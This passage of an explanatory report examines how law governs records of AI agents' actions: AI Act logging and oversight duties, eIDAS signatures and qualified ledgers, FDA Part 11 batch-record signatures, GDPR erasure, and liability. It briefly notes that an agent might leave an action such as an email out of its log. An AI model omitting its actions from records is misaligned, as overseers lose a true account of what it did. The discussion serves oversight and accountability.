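Figuera himself wrote that no service had yet adopted Sello and that none had a reason to. The benefit goes to the agent's owner, while the service has to manage another key and create evidence that someone may use against it. He suggests paying a service only after it issues a receipt. AP2 already calls for a signed receipt from the seller and the payment processor after each purchase. Services that an agent uses without paying, such as a mail server or a public website, would need another incentive.

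## What the law accepts as a record or a signature

Most services have no commercial reason to issue receipts for an agent's actions, and a company has little reason to log what might embarrass it. A legal duty could give both a reason. The EU's AI Act will require logs from some AI systems, but it specifies almost nothing about their form. The rules on electronic signatures are older and much more exact.

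### Logs and human oversight in the AI Act

The duty to log applies to high-risk systems. These include systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and AI safety components in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. A model that drafts a quarterly report probably falls into neither group.

The main rule, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, is that a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its sale. It must also let the deployer, the organisation using it, follow how the system operates.

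Article 12 does not mention hashes, signatures or append-only storage. An ordinary database would satisfy its wording, even if an administrator could edit every entry. The IETF draft on agent identity that Zhao examined does require audit records to be tamper-evident, but an IETF draft creates no legal duty.

The article is equally unspecific about which events to record, as aai-institute's *Record keeping* points out, except for remote biometric identification. For those systems, the log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance notes, gives much the same list as a minimum for every high-risk system, but the article does not support this.

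The 2026 paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply with Article 12 where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. It says many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, which these logs don't show. This is a good reason to log more, but Article 12 names the purposes of logging rather than the events to log, so a regulator could accept a narrower log.

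According to Zhao, Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. A signed approval is weak evidence that these requirements were met. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and a signature on each approval would have been valid. An inspector would learn more from training records and from figures on how often an overseer rejects something.

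Article 19 of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. BAUER GROUP gives the same six-month minimum for deployers under Article 26. If a system's purpose doesn't call for a longer period, its provider could delete a January log in July, which may be before anyone affected has found a lawyer. A company that expects disputes should keep its logs for longer.

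### Late standards and older systems

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and set 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, partly because the technical standards were late. It did not change the wording of the four articles. In September 2026, Zhao still described the guidance on logging as a draft, and none of the drafts Zhao could read explained which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

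Older systems get a long exemption. A provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system in November 2027 can keep selling the same type and model without meeting Article 12, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Logs from high-risk systems may therefore remain patchy for years after the official start.

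The logging rules may also differ between products. The Commission can limit specific duties under the AI Act, including those in Articles 12, 14 and 19, where other EU product law offers equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

### Signatures, seals and ledgers under eIDAS

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, governs electronic signatures and related services. Only a natural person can be a signatory. A company or other legal person instead creates an electronic seal as evidence of the data's origin and integrity. A language model can neither sign nor create a seal in its own right. In the quarterly report's record, Ruth Hallam's signature is an electronic signature, while the server's "system signature" is at most the company's seal.

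A "qualified" signature, the highest grade, needs a certified signing device and a certificate from a qualified provider, which must verify the signer's identity before issuing it. An accredited body audits each provider at least every 24 months, and member states publish signed lists of these providers. The provider may also manage the signing key on the signer's behalf, much as agent companies sign for their customers under AP2, but here the law requires the provider to be audited.

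Courts may not reject a seal, a timestamp or a ledger solely because it is electronic or not qualified. The company can therefore submit its own hash chain as evidence, but it has to persuade the court that the chain is reliable. Qualified services come with a legal presumption, which means that the court starts by accepting certain facts and the other side has to disprove them:

| Qualified service | What the law presumes | What someone still has to prove |
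|---|---|---|
| Seal | The data are intact and come from the stated origin | That the content is right, or that a particular model wrote it |
| Timestamp | The date and time are accurate and the data are intact | Who created the data, and when |
| Archive | The data kept their integrity and origin during storage | That nobody altered them before storage |
| Ledger | The records are intact, and their order is unique and accurate | Who wrote them, at what time, and whether any are missing |

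The 2024 amendment added the ledger, defined as a sequence of records that ensures their integrity and the accuracy of their order. The definition fits a well-run hash chain or Merkle tree and does not mention blockchains. A qualified ledger must make any later change immediately detectable and keep its records in a "unique" order. The second requirement seems to rule out a split view, since an operator with two versions of the log would have two orders.

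The presumption for qualified ledgers covers only the order and integrity of their records, although a qualified ledger must also establish where its records come from. The presumption doesn't cover clock time, so a company that needs to prove a date should add a qualified timestamp. It also doesn't cover completeness. If an agent never reports an email, the ledger will still hold the remaining entries in order (see "Signed logs of agent actions and what they leave out").

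The technical rules for these ledgers are recent. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2531 sets the reference standards, as the web guide *eIDAS* explains, and CEN, the European standards body, published *Policy and security requirements on trust services on electronic ledgers* in 2026. A provider may start a qualified service only after its status appears on a national trusted list. A company should check that list for its supplier, because a product sold as a tamper-proof ledger carries no presumption without that status.

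eIDAS also settles a question about stolen keys that the company could otherwise decide for itself. In the earlier example, a thief copied Hallam's key in March 2027 and the company noticed in May. If the key had a qualified certificate, the company could not backdate the revocation to March, because a revocation takes effect when the provider publishes it. The provider has to do this within 24 hours of the request. Forgeries from March and April would therefore pass the test that the certificate was valid at the time of signing, and Hallam would need other evidence to contest them.

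### A batch record under 21 CFR Part 11

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules for electronic records and signatures, 21 CFR Part 11. A signature must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or approval. The company must also link each signature to its record.

Suppose that a drug maker has a model draft the manufacturing record for a batch of tablets from sensor readings and operators' notes. Lena Oduya, the quality manager, checks the draft and signs this statement, with an invented hash cut to eight characters:

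```
record    batch 2291, version 3, hash a41f7c09
name      Lena Oduya
time      6 October 2026, 11:42 UTC
meaning   approval
```

The hash links the signature to this version of the record, so Oduya has to sign again if the model later corrects a figure. The signed bytes should include the name, time and meaning. If the software only displayed "approval" next to the signature, someone with database access could change a colleague's "review" to "approval", and the signature would still verify.

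Part 11 doesn't apply to a quarterly report, but it is a useful test of Hallam's record, which falls short in three ways. Her signature covers the hash of the report, so the link between the two is sound. But the time in the record is when the server finished the draft, not when she signed. Her name appears only in the certificate or staff directory that a verifier consults. The record also has no field for the meaning of her signature, so she could later say that she had only confirmed receipt. Adding a short field for each of these before she signs would solve all three problems.

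The meaning field shows that Oduya approved the draft but, as with a code review, not how closely she read it. Suppose a sensor recorded 58 °C and the model wrote 53 °C, which is within the permitted range. If the company also had her sign the hash of the sensor data, an investigator could tell which data the approval referred to, but not whether she opened the file.

### Erasing personal data from a permanent log

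Logs of AI systems often contain personal data, such as a customer's name in a prompt. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people request the erasure of such data, but an append-only log is designed to reveal any removal. eIDAS does not affect the GDPR, so a company probably cannot refuse a request just because the data are in a qualified ledger. The AI Act lets data protection law override its six-month minimum for keeping logs.

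Regulation 2026/1744 allows companies to process special categories of personal data, such as health data, to find and correct bias in an AI system. They must delete the data when they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. They must also record why they needed the data. A log that copied every test case would break the deletion rule, so the company should log the reasons permanently and keep the data elsewhere.

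A common solution is to put only hashes in the log. In the Merkle tree from the first section, the operator could delete the text of entry 6 and keep its hash, h6. The root would stay the same, and the proofs for the other seven entries would still work. The log would still show that there had been a sixth entry, but only someone who had kept a copy of the text could check what it was.

Someone might recover a deleted name by hashing every name on the customer list and looking for a match, as with the redacted location of a photo. The software should therefore hash each entry together with random bytes, and delete those bytes along with the text.

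The other solution is to encrypt each person's entries with a separate key and destroy that key on request. This also works for copies that outsiders have downloaded, which the operator can't delete. It has several weaknesses:

- The company has to destroy every copy of the key, including those in backups.
- Anyone who decrypted the entry earlier may still have the text.
- The time and length of the entry remain visible and may identify someone.
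- An attacker who has kept the encrypted entry can read it if the encryption is ever broken.

It also matters who holds the key. In Figuera's Sello protocol, services encrypt their receipts for the agent's owner. If a receipt concerns a third person, that person depends on the owner to destroy the key, and by destroying it the owner would lose every other receipt encrypted to that key.

eIDAS takes its definition of personal data from the GDPR, so it does not itself determine whether the remaining hash is still personal data. As long as the company has the random bytes or the customer's text, it can link the hash to the person, so it would be prudent to treat the hash as personal data until both are gone.

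The log also contains signers' personal data. An eIDAS certificate may use a pseudonym instead of a name, as long as the verifier can tell it is a pseudonym. This would keep Hallam's name out of a public ledger, but Oduya could not use one because Part 11 requires her name. For records that must stay readable for a fixed period, a qualified archive is often the better choice. The law presumes the integrity and origin of records kept in one, and its definition of archiving includes deletion. The company could archive the full report and enter only its hash in the ledger.

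### Who answers for a signed mistake

Suppose the batch with the wrong temperature harms patients. Every signature is still valid, and every presumption in the table above still holds, because none of them concerns whether the figure is right. The records can establish who approved which text but not who is legally responsible, a limit Zhao notes for agent logs.

The company that issued Oduya's certificate is unlikely to be responsible for the temperature. Under eIDAS, providers of signature services can be liable under national law for damage caused by failures in their own service, such as issuing a certificate in Oduya's name to an impostor. Qualified providers must have enough money or insurance to pay for such damage. Providers can limit their liability by telling customers in advance what the service is not suitable for.

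The drug maker is the more obvious party to answer for the mistake, because it chose the model, sold the tablets and put its name to the record. The model cannot be a signatory, and a seal on its draft would be the company's. How much the company can recover from the model's supplier depends on their contract and national law. A signed model manifest and a saved prompt would help show whether the supplier's model misread the data or the company's software passed on the wrong reading.

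Oduya's own position should depend on what she could have checked. If the company gave her the sensor data and enough time to compare them with the records, her approval is strong evidence that she missed something she had agreed to look for. If it sent her forty records an hour, her signature is better evidence of how the company organised the review than of a failure on her part.
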